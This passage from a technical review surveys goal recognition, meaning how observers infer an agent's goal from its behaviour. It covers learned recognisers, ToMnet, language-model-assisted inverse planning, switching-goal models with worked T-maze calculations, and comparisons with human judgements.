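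The benchmark also adds Gaussian noise to the values of states and actions, under the heading "trace optimality". Noise that changes an action before the agent carries it out makes the agent behave erratically, and its effects can accumulate, whereas noise in only the recorded state mimics a faulty sensor. Shamir and colleagues report results by observability and type of sample, but not by type of noise, so they don't show which of these problems a recogniser handles badly.

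The table gives the published percentage accuracy after the first 30 per cent of the path and after all of it. DRACO trains a separate network to pursue each goal and favours the goal whose network would have acted most like the agent (*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, 2025). GC-DRACO and GC-AURA use one network for all goals. The two GRAML programs compare the observed path with example paths. GRAQL, which its developers also tested on noisy observations, works only in the grids and is not in the table.

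| Environment | DRACO | GC-DRACO | GC-AURA | BG-GRAML | GC-GRAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 90 → 98 | 86 → 98 | 87 → 98 | 79 → 88 | 82 → 90 |
| Parking | 100 → 95 | 54 → 54 | 53 → 53 | 93 → 92 | 54 → 85 |
| Four rooms | 56 → 87 | 22 → 22 | 22 → 22 | 75 → 96 | 68 → 97 |
| Central obstacle | 57 → 87 | 26 → 26 | 25 → 25 | 40 → 80 | 36 → 60 |

More evidence does not improve the scores of GC-DRACO and GC-AURA in the four-room maze, the car park or the maze with the central obstacle. DRACO improves greatly in both mazes, so the weakness probably lies in the shared network rather than in the problems.

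GC-GRAML's accuracy in the maze with the central obstacle rises from 36 to 73 per cent as the observer sees more of the path, then falls to 60 per cent when it sees all of it. An ideal observer would not get worse on average with more evidence, but the fall may be due to chance. Judging by the design, each figure is based on only about 25 cases, which gives a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points.

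DRACO's results may also overstate how well it would work in practice. gr-libs comes with pre-trained agents that both generate the behaviour and support the recognition programs. If DRACO compares the behaviour with the same network that produced it, it has a better model of the agent than a real observer would.

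## Observers trained on examples of behaviour

Inverse planning needs a model of the agent, which a designer usually writes by hand. The standard Boltzmann-rational model fails when an agent departs from the best route in the same way every time.

Suppose an agent in the T-maze tends to look into the right arm first, so its first corridor step is to the right in nine episodes out of ten, whatever its goal. A step to the right is then equally likely under L and R, so it is no evidence about the goal, but an observer that assumes a reliability of 0.8 gives R a probability of 80 per cent after seeing it. Changing β doesn't help, because every positive β makes a step towards the goal more likely than a step away from it. An observer that had seen ten earlier walks to each goal could count the first steps and learn to disregard them.

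Elhadad and colleagues give a more natural example. A person leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or an office to the south-east, and usually walks to the shop via a park to the north. If they set off east, the office is the better guess. An observer that only checks for shortest routes can't distinguish the two goals, because walking east begins a shortest route to both.

Learning the agent model from examples avoids this problem, but it requires examples that are labelled with goals and come from agents similar to the one in the test.

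### ToMnet

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the whole agent model from behaviour. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others. The paper's network, ToMnet, has no built-in planner or assumption of rationality. For each agent in training, it receives some of the agent's past episodes and a new maze, and predicts what the agent will do there. One part of the network condenses the past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent's character. Another part condenses the current episode so far. A third combines the two summaries to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

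The simplest test used agents without goals, which picked each action with fixed probabilities. ToMnet's predictions were close to the exact Bayesian answer for the population it had trained on, and got worse on agents from a different population. A trained observer therefore gets its assumption about the agent from the training set instead of a formula. A network trained on T-maze agents with reliability 0.8 would learn to multiply the odds by 4 at each corridor step, and would still do so for an agent with reliability 0.6.

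Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet on goal-directed agents in 11-by-11 grids with random walls and four objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards, nearly all of them for a single object, and planned the best route to it. ToMnet received one move from each of up to ten past mazes, and its predictions for a new maze improved with the number of moves. Without any past moves, it still predicted behaviour common to all the agents, such as moving out of a corner. The researchers did not train it to report rewards, but when they limited the character description to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object clustered together.

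They then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for each move, so that these agents generally went to the closest object. If an agent had once walked a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the orange object again from anywhere in the new maze. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take another nearby one. This is sensible, because the agent may have chosen the object more because it was close than because it preferred that object.

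Later tests used agents that were themselves neural networks, 120 for training and another 120 for testing. The test agents had different random seeds but came from the same three types: blind agents, agents that saw a 5-by-5 window but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred an agent's type from its behaviour. It also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

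The best-known result concerns false beliefs. Agents had to reach a star before taking their favourite object, and when they stepped on the star there was a 10 per cent chance that the objects would swap places. An agent that could not see the swap kept heading for the object's old location. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, but it mostly predicted a change of course only when the swap was close enough for the agent to see, even when its training had included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret this as an implicit grasp of false belief, but a simpler rule, that an agent's next move depends mainly on what is near it, would produce much of the same pattern.

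### Learning a policy for each goal

Goal recognition asks for one label from a list, and several programs get it by learning a separate policy for each candidate. GRAQL, from *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, does this by trial and error. For each goal, a learner practises for 500 episodes with a reward of 100 at the goal, nothing elsewhere and a discount factor of 0.9. The result is a table of values Q for every action in every state. The observer then compares the behaviour with each table, using one of three measures:

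- MaxUtil adds up the values of the observed actions and picks the goal with the highest total.
- KL-divergence turns the values into action probabilities and measures how far these are from a policy that always takes the observed actions.
- Divergence point finds the first observed action that a goal's policy gives a probability of 0.1 or less, and prefers the goal for which this happens latest.

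In the T-maze, a wrong turn adds two steps, so once learning is complete its value is 0.9², or 0.81, times that of the correct turn. GRAQL makes probabilities proportional to values, which gives the correct turn a probability of only 55 per cent. This describes a competent agent poorly, but it is enough to rank the goals.

MaxUtil has a more serious weakness. If L is three cells from the junction and R is seven, the first step up the stem has a value of 59 for L and 39 for R. The observer already favours L, although an agent would take the same step towards either goal.

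The tests covered block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid. Each had ten problems, with four similar candidate goals per problem. For the detour tests, the researchers inserted two wrong actions at a random point and replanned from there, which made each path four actions longer. The table gives F-scores, including those of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method for comparison.

| Domain | Method | 10% seen | 50% seen | 100% seen | 50%, detour | 100%, detour |
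|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | KL-divergence | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Blocks | MaxUtil | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Blocks | Ramírez and Geffner | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Hanoi | KL-divergence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hanoi | MaxUtil | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Hanoi | Ramírez and Geffner | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Grid | KL-divergence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
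| Grid | MaxUtil | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Grid | Ramírez and Geffner | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The paths average 8 to 12 steps, so an observer given 10 per cent of a path sees about one step. GRAQL does well with so little partly because it also receives the state in which the agent took that step, and a position in mid-path reveals a good deal about the earlier steps. Ramírez and Geffner's method uses only the actions. When MaxUtil received only actions, its precision in the grid fell to 0.23, about the same as guessing one of four goals. In the block and Hanoi domains, it still outperformed Ramírez and Geffner's method.

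Detours hurt KL-divergence most, especially when half the steps were missing. In the grid they hardly affected Ramírez and Geffner's method, probably because a detour adds a similar cost under every goal and so does not change how the goals rank. Each figure is based on ten problems, so a difference of 0.1 may reflect a single problem.

### Learning from demonstrations

GRAQL learns how the world works without a hand-written description, but it trains without examples of the agent's behaviour. Its policies follow the most efficient route they have learned to each goal, so it would misread the person who likes the park. GRAIL, by Elhadad and colleagues, instead learns each policy from demonstrations, using one of three methods. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour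 from the demonstrations. AIRL works similarly but also learns a reward function. With all three methods, the observer infers the goal whose policy best matches the agent's actions.

The test of regular bias recreates the park example in the 9-by-9 grid, with goals in the two right-hand corners. The agent reaches the upper corner by going north and then east, and the lower one by going east and then south. When 20 to 40 per cent of the path was visible, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score, while GRAQL's was between 0.3 and 0.5.

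This is strong evidence that the rational model fails, but weaker evidence for learning. Every path starts from the same square, and the first move north or east reveals the goal to anyone who has seen earlier walks, so memorising one demonstration per goal would have been enough to identify it.

Elhadad and colleagues also tested an agent that makes needless half-turns before each action and one that takes the shortest path without them. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

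| Behaviour | Goals | Path seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Needless turns | 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest path | 4 | 30% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

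GRAIL's advantage is clearest when the agent wastes moves and there are many goals. On shortest paths, GRAQL beat cloning in all nine combinations of goals and visibility, and GAIL beat GRAQL only when there were six goals. An observer built on the assumption that agents are efficient should do well when they are, particularly against a network trained on only seven demonstrations of each goal.

In the robot-arm test, the arm reaches for one of four points, and the observer sees only the first 2 per cent of the movement. The networks trained on 150 demonstrations per goal. Elhadad and colleagues added random noise of two kinds and two sizes to the arm's actions, and report gains in F1 of up to about 0.4 over DRACO, which learns its policies from rewards. Cloning did best at every noise level, while AIRL and DRACO lagged behind. The results for movements without noise are inconsistent within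 the paper. GRAIL matches DRACO or falls slightly behind according to the introduction, but all three versions of GRAIL beat DRACO according to the results section.

Cloning is also fast to train, taking about 5 seconds per goal in the grid, compared with 300 for GRAQL. But each new candidate goal needs its own demonstrations and network, and the largest test had six goals.

### Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

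An agent that walks past a café may dislike it or think it is closed. ToMnet's character description can mix these two explanations. Doering and colleagues built a network that outputs the agent's preferences and beliefs separately, and a simulator in which both are known.

Each simulated pedestrian has stable preferences among the six categories of place and among the four places in each category. It also has beliefs about which of the 24 places are open, although in reality they all are. For each walk, the simulator draws a category, then a place in that category that the pedestrian believes is open, then one of several short routes. If the pedestrian thinks its favourite café is closed, it usually goes to another place to eat.

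The training data consist of 2,040 walks by 15 agents under eight sets of beliefs. In one set the agent believes everything is open, and in each of the others it wrongly believes three to five places are closed. The test data include 15 new agents, with independently drawn preferences, and two new sets of beliefs.

The network uses ten of the agent's past walks to estimate how much the agent wants to visit each place. It combines those walks with five recent ones to estimate which places the agent believes are open. If an agent used to visit a place often and has lately stopped, it may think the place has closed. A final stage predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path, with no other access to the agent's history. This restriction lets researchers edit either estimate and observe the effect on the prediction. The network receives the true preferences, beliefs and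 destinations during training, but only walks during testing.

Halfway along the path, the network scores 36.3 per cent, against 34.8 per cent for the Bayesian observer that serves as an approximate ceiling. The difference is about seven episodes out of 480, so it may be chance. If it is real, it probably comes from the network's estimate of the agents' preferences, which matters most while the path still fits many destinations. The Bayesian observer estimates preferences by counting past visits, and a handful of walks can't cover 24 places. The network can also use regularities it learned in training, including those of the same 15 agents. With new agents, the Bayesian observer leads by 40.4 to 36.1 per cent.

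At the end of the path, the network scores 55.6 per cent and the Bayesian observer 93.1 per cent, partly because the network averages over steps and so gives the arrival little weight. Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Bayesian observer already leads by 67.7 to 58.5 per cent at nine tenths of the path. The Bayesian observer knows the distances on the map and multiplies the evidence from each step, whereas the network has to learn from coordinates how people walk to places.

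The Bayesian observer is only an approximate ceiling because it uses a rough estimate of preferences and a simplified model of movement. Its formula also has no term for beliefs, so it can still give a high probability to a place that the agent likes but thinks is closed. At the end of the path, its accuracy of 93.1 per cent is too low for a ceiling, because an observer that was told the walk was over could reach 100 per cent by naming the place where the agent stopped.

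With the two new sets of beliefs, the network scored 34.4 per cent at the halfway point. A control network with the same training targets, but whose final stage had full access to the agent's history, scored 28.5 per cent.

The belief estimates themselves are poor. On the validation episodes, they are right for 76.1 per cent of places, but calling every place open would be right for about 86 per cent. On the test episodes, the network's F1 for places that agents wrongly believe closed is about 0.39, compared with 0.24 for calling every place closed.

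In a further experiment, agents believed that more places were closed, and the F1 score rose to 0.52. Doering and colleagues conclude that the earlier weakness arose largely because closed places were rare. However, labelling every place closed would now score about 0.46, so the network's margin over that rule shrank. Removing the belief output changed goal-prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point.

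### Language models as observers

A language model has learned much about people from text, so it can act as an observer without any training on the task. Researchers can describe the behaviour and ask the model for the agent's goal. Or they can have the model supply the parts of inverse planning that designers used to write by hand, and leave the calculation to an ordinary program.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* compares these approaches. In its main task, an agent can eat at a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant. It walks past the first two, which are open, until it can see that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that it prefers Japanese food to Chinese, and Chinese to Mexican.

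GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, then estimated how likely each possible action was under each hypothesis. A program combined these estimates by Bayes' rule and gave the correct hypothesis a probability of 48.4 per cent. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the probabilities, it gave that hypothesis 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent it would get from an even split. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 11.9 per cent. Under two more elaborate prompting methods, GPT-4o gave increasing probability to a preference for Chinese food, which the agent ended up eating.

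A second study tested seven language models on ten paths. When ordinary code applied Bayes' rule, all seven models produced probabilities that correlated with those of an exact Bayesian observer, and GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.94. Only three models' probabilities correlated with the observer's when the models did the arithmetic themselves.

The method also answered questions about people searching for objects in a flat. With GPT-4 it scored 67.5 per cent, compared with 34.0 for GPT-4 alone, 74.0 for humans and 61.7 for an earlier hybrid of inverse planning and a language model. Its lead over that hybrid comes from one type of question, in which the person's beliefs have just changed (80.4 against 30.7 per cent). The older hybrid did better on the other three types, averaging 72 per cent against 63.

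The restaurant study still needed a written description of the scene. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the instructions and video frames that human participants see. In its system, LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash writes code for the rules of the environment and a model of the agent, and identifies the contents of each grid square. An extension of SIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' search-based observer, then does the inference.

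Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on variants of the maze with doors, keys and gems, changing the rules in the instructions. They scored it by its correlation with people's ratings of the possible goals, not by how often it found the true goal. The last column of the table shows how well two halves of the human group agreed with each other.

| Rule | Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | o3, prompted | LIRAS without inference program | LIRAS | People |
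|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key per door | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Key and door differ in colour | 0.12 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Two players | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Without the inference program, Gemini wrote the same code but had to judge the goals itself. It scored much lower, so reading the scene was not the only difficulty. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 beat LIRAS under two of the five rules and fell well behind only with reusable keys. In one such video, people thought gem B was the most likely goal when each key opened one door, but rated A and B about equal when keys were reusable. LIRAS's ratings changed in the same way, while o3 went from rating the two gems about equal to favouring B.

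A third way to use language models is to predict behaviour without inferring goals. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. It weights each program by Bayes' rule, assuming that the agent follows the program with probability 1 − ε at each step, and uses the weighted programs to predict the next action.

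Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid with ten kinds of scripted agent and in a household simulator where a language model controlled the robot. They report that ROTE was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, which included a cloned policy, a prompted language model and a hybrid that infers goals. In the grid, ROTE also predicted people's moves about as well as other people did. ROTE looks for scripts, so the scripted agents suit it, but the household robot and the human players were not following known programs.

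Predicting actions is also easier than naming a goal. In the T-maze, "turn left at the junction" and "walk to L" are different programs that predict the same steps. ROTE can give both a high weight and still predict every step correctly, as long as the layout stays the same.

Several newer language models have come out since these comparisons, so the figures for prompting alone are out of date. Across the five gem-maze rules, the average correlation rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.72 for o3, compared with 0.76 for LIRAS, which suggests that stronger models need less help from a separate inference program. But in the 2026 tests on classical planning problems, GPT-5.4 did worse than simple landmark counting even when it was given every action, though the prompt may have lowered its score.

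## Inferring goals that switch during an episode

The observers described so far assume that the agent keeps one goal throughout the episode, so they are slow to notice a change. Suppose an agent in the T-maze walks three steps to the right along the corridor and then changes its goal from R to L. The three steps to the right put the odds for R at 64 to 1, and each step to the left divides them by 4. After two steps left, the odds are still 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. They are even after the third step, and L becomes more likely than R only after the fourth.

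The delay grows with the length of the earlier walk. After ten steps to the right, the observer needs to see eleven to the left, because it gives old and recent steps equal weight.

Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER 2.0*, describe the same fault in robots that help a human operator drive them. If the robot assumes the operator's goal is constant, its estimate can get "stuck" on the first target. If it detects switches too readily, its help can alternate between two targets while the operator's movements are ambiguous.

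### Adding a switch rate

The usual remedy is a switch rate h, the probability that the goal changes at each step. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) uses a simple version. With K candidate goals, the agent keeps its current goal with probability 1 − h and changes to each of the others with probability h / (K − 1). Each time the agent acts, the observer updates its belief about the goal in two stages.

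1. It lets the goal change, by moving some probability from each goal to the others:
P(g_t | a₁ … a_{t−1}) = Σ P(g_t | g_{t−1}) × P(g_{t−1} | a₁ … a_{t−1}), where the sum runs over all goals g_{t−1} that the agent might have had before.
2. It weighs the new action, as in ordinary inverse planning:
P(g_t | a₁ … a_t) ∝ P(a_t | s_{t−1}, g_t) × P(g_t | a₁ … a_{t−1}).

If there are two goals and the agent switches between them with probability h, a probability p that its goal is R becomes (1 − h)p + h(1 − p) after the possible switch. When h = 0.05, this equals 0.05 + 0.9p.

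After three steps to the right, this observer gives R a probability of 0.97, slightly less than the fixed-goal observer's 0.98. Before it considers the next step, it lowers this probability to 0.92, or odds of about 12 to 1. The step to the left then divides the odds by 4, which leaves R with a probability of 0.75. For the next step left, the same two operations lower the probability to 0.72 and then to 0.40. The observer now prefers L after two steps left, half as many as the fixed-goal observer needs. The probability at which the observer should announce a switch is a separate choice.

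This calculation is the forward pass of a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random and visible outputs depend on it. Here the hidden state is the goal and the outputs are the actions. The actions also depend on where the agent is, but the observer can see that, so the calculation is the same. When h = 0, it reduces to the product formula for a fixed goal.

Letting the goal change also limits how much old evidence can accumulate. There is always a 5 per cent chance that the goal has just changed, so the odds for R before a new step can never exceed 19 to 1. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives this limit for any problem in which the source of the evidence can switch between two alternatives. The limit is (1 − h) / h, where h is the chance of a switch. In the T-maze, the probability of R never rises above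 about 0.983, even after another step to the right. Two steps to the left are therefore enough to make L the likelier goal, however many steps to the right came before them.

### What a high switch rate costs

An observer that always allows for a switch discards useful evidence when the goal has not changed. The table shows how often three observers correctly identify the agent's current goal after five steps on the corridor. In one case the goal is R throughout, and in the other it changes from R to L after the third step.

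| Assumed switch rate | Correct if the goal stays R (%) | Correct if the goal changes to L (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2 | 34.6 |
| 0.05 | 92.7 | 67.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 80 | 80 |

Assuming a switch rate of 0.05 lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when the goal never changes and raises it by almost 33 when it does, so in this maze a small assumed rate protects against switches with little loss. The loss is far larger at a rate of 0.2, because the odds before a new step can then never exceed 4 to 1, and a single step in the other direction cancels odds of that size. The observer therefore always names the goal that the last step pointed to, as the last-move rule does, and its accuracy stays at 80 per cent however long it watches. This happens whenever the observer assumes that a switch is at least as likely as a mistaken step. At a rate of 0.5, the probabilities it assigns to the goals,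 as well as the goal it names, depend only on the last step.

Inferring a goal that switches is harder when each action gives little evidence about it. Glaze and colleagues show that when evidence is weak, an observer has to choose between noticing changes quickly and identifying a steady source reliably, but with strong evidence it can do both fairly well.

People seem to adjust this compromise to their surroundings. In one of their tasks, participants saw a star on a screen in each trial and judged which of two triangles it came from. The probability that the source would switch varied between blocks of trials, from 0.05 to 0.95, and nobody told the participants what it was. The switch rates implied by their choices correlated at 0.72 with the real ones. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* reports that, in a similar task, about 77 per cent of participants did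 better than a rule that adds up all the evidence equally, which is the fixed-goal observer's method, and 88 per cent did better than a rule that uses only the latest sample.

The assumption that agents switch goals at a constant rate can be wrong. In *Agents and Devices*, the rate falls over time, to 1 / (t + 1) at step t. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents a method that infers a separate reward function for each goal, and tests it on a simulated agent that gets frustrated. Each time the agent runs into a barrier, the probability that it will give up rises by 0.15, up to a maximum of 0.9. An observer that assumed a constant rate would expect too many switches early on and too few after the agent had hit several barriers.

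### Looking back over the whole path

In retrospective inference, the observer also uses what the agent did later. It needs a backward pass, which starts at the end of the path and works towards the beginning. For each step t and goal g, the backward pass computes B_t(g), the probability of all the later actions if the agent had goal g at step t:

B_t(g) = Σ P(g′ | g) × P(a_{t+1} | s_t, g′) × B_{t+1}(g′), where the sum is over all goals g′ the agent might have had at the next step.

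At the last step, B_t(g) is 1 for every goal because no later actions remain. The observer multiplies B_t(g) by the probability from the forward pass, then rescales the products to sum to one. No action counts twice, because the forward pass covers actions up to step t and the backward pass covers only those after it.

The table shows the probability of R when the agent takes three corridor steps to the right and four to the left. The retrospective figures use all seven steps.

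| Step | Direction | Fixed goal, online | Switch rate 0.05, online | Switch rate 0.05, retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2 | right | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 3 | right | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 4 | left | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 5 | left | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 6 | left | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 7 | left | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the fourth step, the online estimate is still that R is probably the goal. Three more steps to the left follow, and in hindsight the probability that R was the goal at the fourth step is only 0.20. These later steps also make the goal at the third step less certain, because the agent may have switched to L just before that step and then taken it by mistake.

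A fixed-goal observer assumes that the agent had only one goal, so when it judges past steps it has to give the same answer for all of them. After seven steps it gives R a probability of 0.20, even for the first three, when the agent was walking steadily towards R.

The computation needed for both passes grows with the square of the number of goals, because the observer considers a change from every goal to every other one. This amount is trivial for two goals and still manageable for a few dozen.

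### Do people expect goals to change?

Baker and colleagues (2009) compared this kind of observer with three others as an account of how people judge goals. Volunteers watched a figure move through a maze and judged which of three letters, A, B or C, it was heading for. A and B were always in the upper and lower right-hand corners, while C had four possible positions. The maze had a wall that was either solid or had a gap in the middle. To make each path, the researchers chose a goal and, if there was a gap, decided whether the figure would go through it or around the wall. Stopping the paths at different points gave 99 different animations.

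The retrospective task used 95 stimuli made from the same paths. The cover story was that the figures were intelligent aliens that could pass through gaps but not walls.

All four models assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, but they differ in what they allow its goal to be:

- The fixed-goal model assumes one destination for the whole path.
- The switching model lets the destination change with a constant probability after each step.
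- The subgoal model keeps one final destination but lets the agent visit one other square on the way.
- The last-move model looks only at the latest step. It is the switching model with the rate set so high that the agent picks a new goal at random every time.

The researchers fitted each model's parameters to people's ratings. They used cross-validation, testing each model on data left out of the fitting, so that the more flexible models had no unfair advantage. The table gives the average correlations.

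| Model | Online | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Switching goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

In the online task, the switching model did only slightly better than the last-move model. On most trials the agent headed fairly directly for one goal, and all four models gave similar answers. Their answers differed on the trials with a gap in the wall, after 10 and 11 steps.

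Suppose the figure ignores the gap and goes around the wall. An agent bound for B would have saved time by using the gap, so the early part of the path points to A. The tenth step fits A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. So did the three models that take the earlier path into account, while the last-move model rated the two about equal. On some of these paths, the eleventh step then led clearly towards B. People immediately favoured B, as did the switching and last-move models. The subgoal model moved only weakly towards B and the fixed-goal model still favoured A, so only the switching model matched people at both steps.

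The retrospective task separated the models more sharply. The fixed-goal and subgoal models must give the same answer for every point on a path, like the fixed-goal observer that looks back in the T-maze, but people's answers varied along the path. In Baker and colleagues' 2007 paper, which reports the same two tasks, people's retrospective ratings correlated at 0.89 with other people's online ratings at the same points, so knowing how the path ended had changed their view of its earlier parts surprisingly little.

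The best-fitting switch rate was 0.25 in the online task and 0.65 in the retrospective one. These rates apparently include cases in which the agent randomly picks the goal it already had, so with three goals the real rates of change would be about 0.17 and 0.43. An ideal observer would have used the same rate in both tasks, because the paths were the same. Baker and colleagues suggest that the retrospective question may have led people to expect changes.

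These correlations measure agreement with people's judgements, and the figure's real goal never changed during a path. When the figure went around the wall and then turned towards B, its goal had been B all along, and it had taken a poor route. People and the switching model named the right goal after the eleventh step, but they were wrong about the first ten. The study is good evidence that people explain such paths by a change of goal, but it can't show how well a switching observer does when goals really change.

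### A test with real switches

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a robot can infer a simulated cook's current recipe from the cook's actions when that recipe may change during an episode. The cook starts on one of 30 recipes and may change once, at a random point, to any of the other 29, which gives 870 possible switches. One version of the cook never changes recipe, a second may change, and a third may change and also makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its steps. Comparing the robot's results across the three can show whether it fails because of the switch or because of the mistakes.

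The main baseline is a forward filter of the kind described above. When the cook kept to one recipe, the filter and the new method both made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task. The new method did better when the cook changed recipe, settling on the right answer sooner and being right more of the time, whether or not the cook made mistakes.

Ghose and colleagues explain this by the steps that recipes share. Someone who has fetched berries for a smoothie can still use them in a parfait, so those earlier actions remain relevant after the change. Their method looks for large sets of past actions that fit a single recipe and drops the rest. They argue that the filter, in contrast, relies too much on the latest actions. The comparison does not isolate this difference, because their robot also chooses actions so that the cook's next step will be more revealing, while the baseline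 infers the recipe passively.

### Switch, subgoal, detour or mistake?

Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and started on the next. She may also just be behaving erratically. An observer that assumes goals switch at some rate will tend to treat any long enough reversal as a new goal, so a benchmark needs trials in which the agent is instead moving through a series of errands or behaving erratically.

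Mistakes are the easiest to separate from switches, because a run of them quickly becomes improbable. If an agent in the T-maze has goal R and takes one step left, a mistake is 4.75 times as likely as a switch, given a switch rate of 0.05. After three steps left, a switch before the first step is 3.4 times as likely as three mistakes in a row. If the agent instead steps left and then right, a single mistake is about 90 times as likely as a switch to L and back.

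*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of mistake by how far someone goes before turning back. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, they probably took a mistaken action. If they walk all the way to the bus stop first, they more probably made a mistaken plan, forgetting that they would need the keys. An observer that assumes goals can switch would infer a change of goal from the long walk back, although the person wanted to catch the bus the whole time.

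They built 16 paths for the maze with doors, keys and gems, grouped by whether they showed optimal behaviour, mistaken actions, plans that led to backtracking, or plans that locked the agent out for good. Their observer extends the limited-planning model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues by also allowing for unintended actions. Across all 16 paths, its guesses correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people. Models that allowed only for unintended actions did slightly better on the paths with mistaken actions but much worse on those with flawed plans, a difference that an average over all the paths would have hidden.

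A third kind of mistake makes it unclear what counts as a switch. In the block-stacking task, the agent sometimes wanted to spell "pear" but briefly aimed for "paer" before correcting itself. Its immediate goal changed twice, while the word it meant to spell stayed the same. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants for the intended word and paid them according to the probability they gave it. Participants recognised "pear" as soon as the letters were stacked in the wrong order, and remained confident while the agent fixed the mistake. If the benchmark had asked for the agent's current goal at each step, the same answers would have been wrong for part of the episode. Before generating any labels, a designer therefore has to decide whether the goal is the intended word or the agent's immediate target.

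Subgoals are harder, because a single path may fit a subgoal and a switch equally well. Suppose a locked door blocks the way to L, and the key lies in the right arm. An agent that wants L throughout would walk right, pick up the key and then go left. An agent that first wanted the key for its own sake and then switched its goal to L would take the same steps. Removing the door would distinguish the two agents, because only the second would still go right. Gandhi and colleagues use this design in the instrumental tasks of their infant benchmark.

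Starting the agent somewhere else can also reveal a subgoal. In a third experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 23 people up to four paths by the same figure to the same visible goal, usually from different starting points. After each path, people judged whether the figure, if it began from a new start, would take a direct path or a longer one through a particular square. If the figure had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through that square, people expected it to do so again, and their expectation was stronger when the detours were longer. If a wall had forced the figure past the square, they expected it to take the direct path.

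The subgoal model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's judgements, compared with 0.54 for the switching model and −0.03 for the fixed-goal model. The switching model treats each detour as a random change of goal, so it predicts more random changes instead of another visit to the same square.

Testing how an observer interprets detours around obstacles requires comparing layouts. In the 2009 mazes, the same path around the wall is efficient if the wall is solid and wasteful if it has a gap. Early in the path, people gave B a lower probability when the figure had passed up the gap than when the wall was solid. An observer that reports a switch to B in both layouts is responding to the turn and ignoring the available routes.

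The table lists trials that a designer could use to separate the four explanations.

| Cause of the turn | Change to make | What the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken step | Let the episode continue | Soon return to its earlier direction |
| Subgoal, such as a key | Remove the locked door | Go straight to the final goal |
| Detour around a wall | Open a gap in the wall | Take the shorter route |
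| Random switch | Run more episodes | Turn at different points, or not at all |

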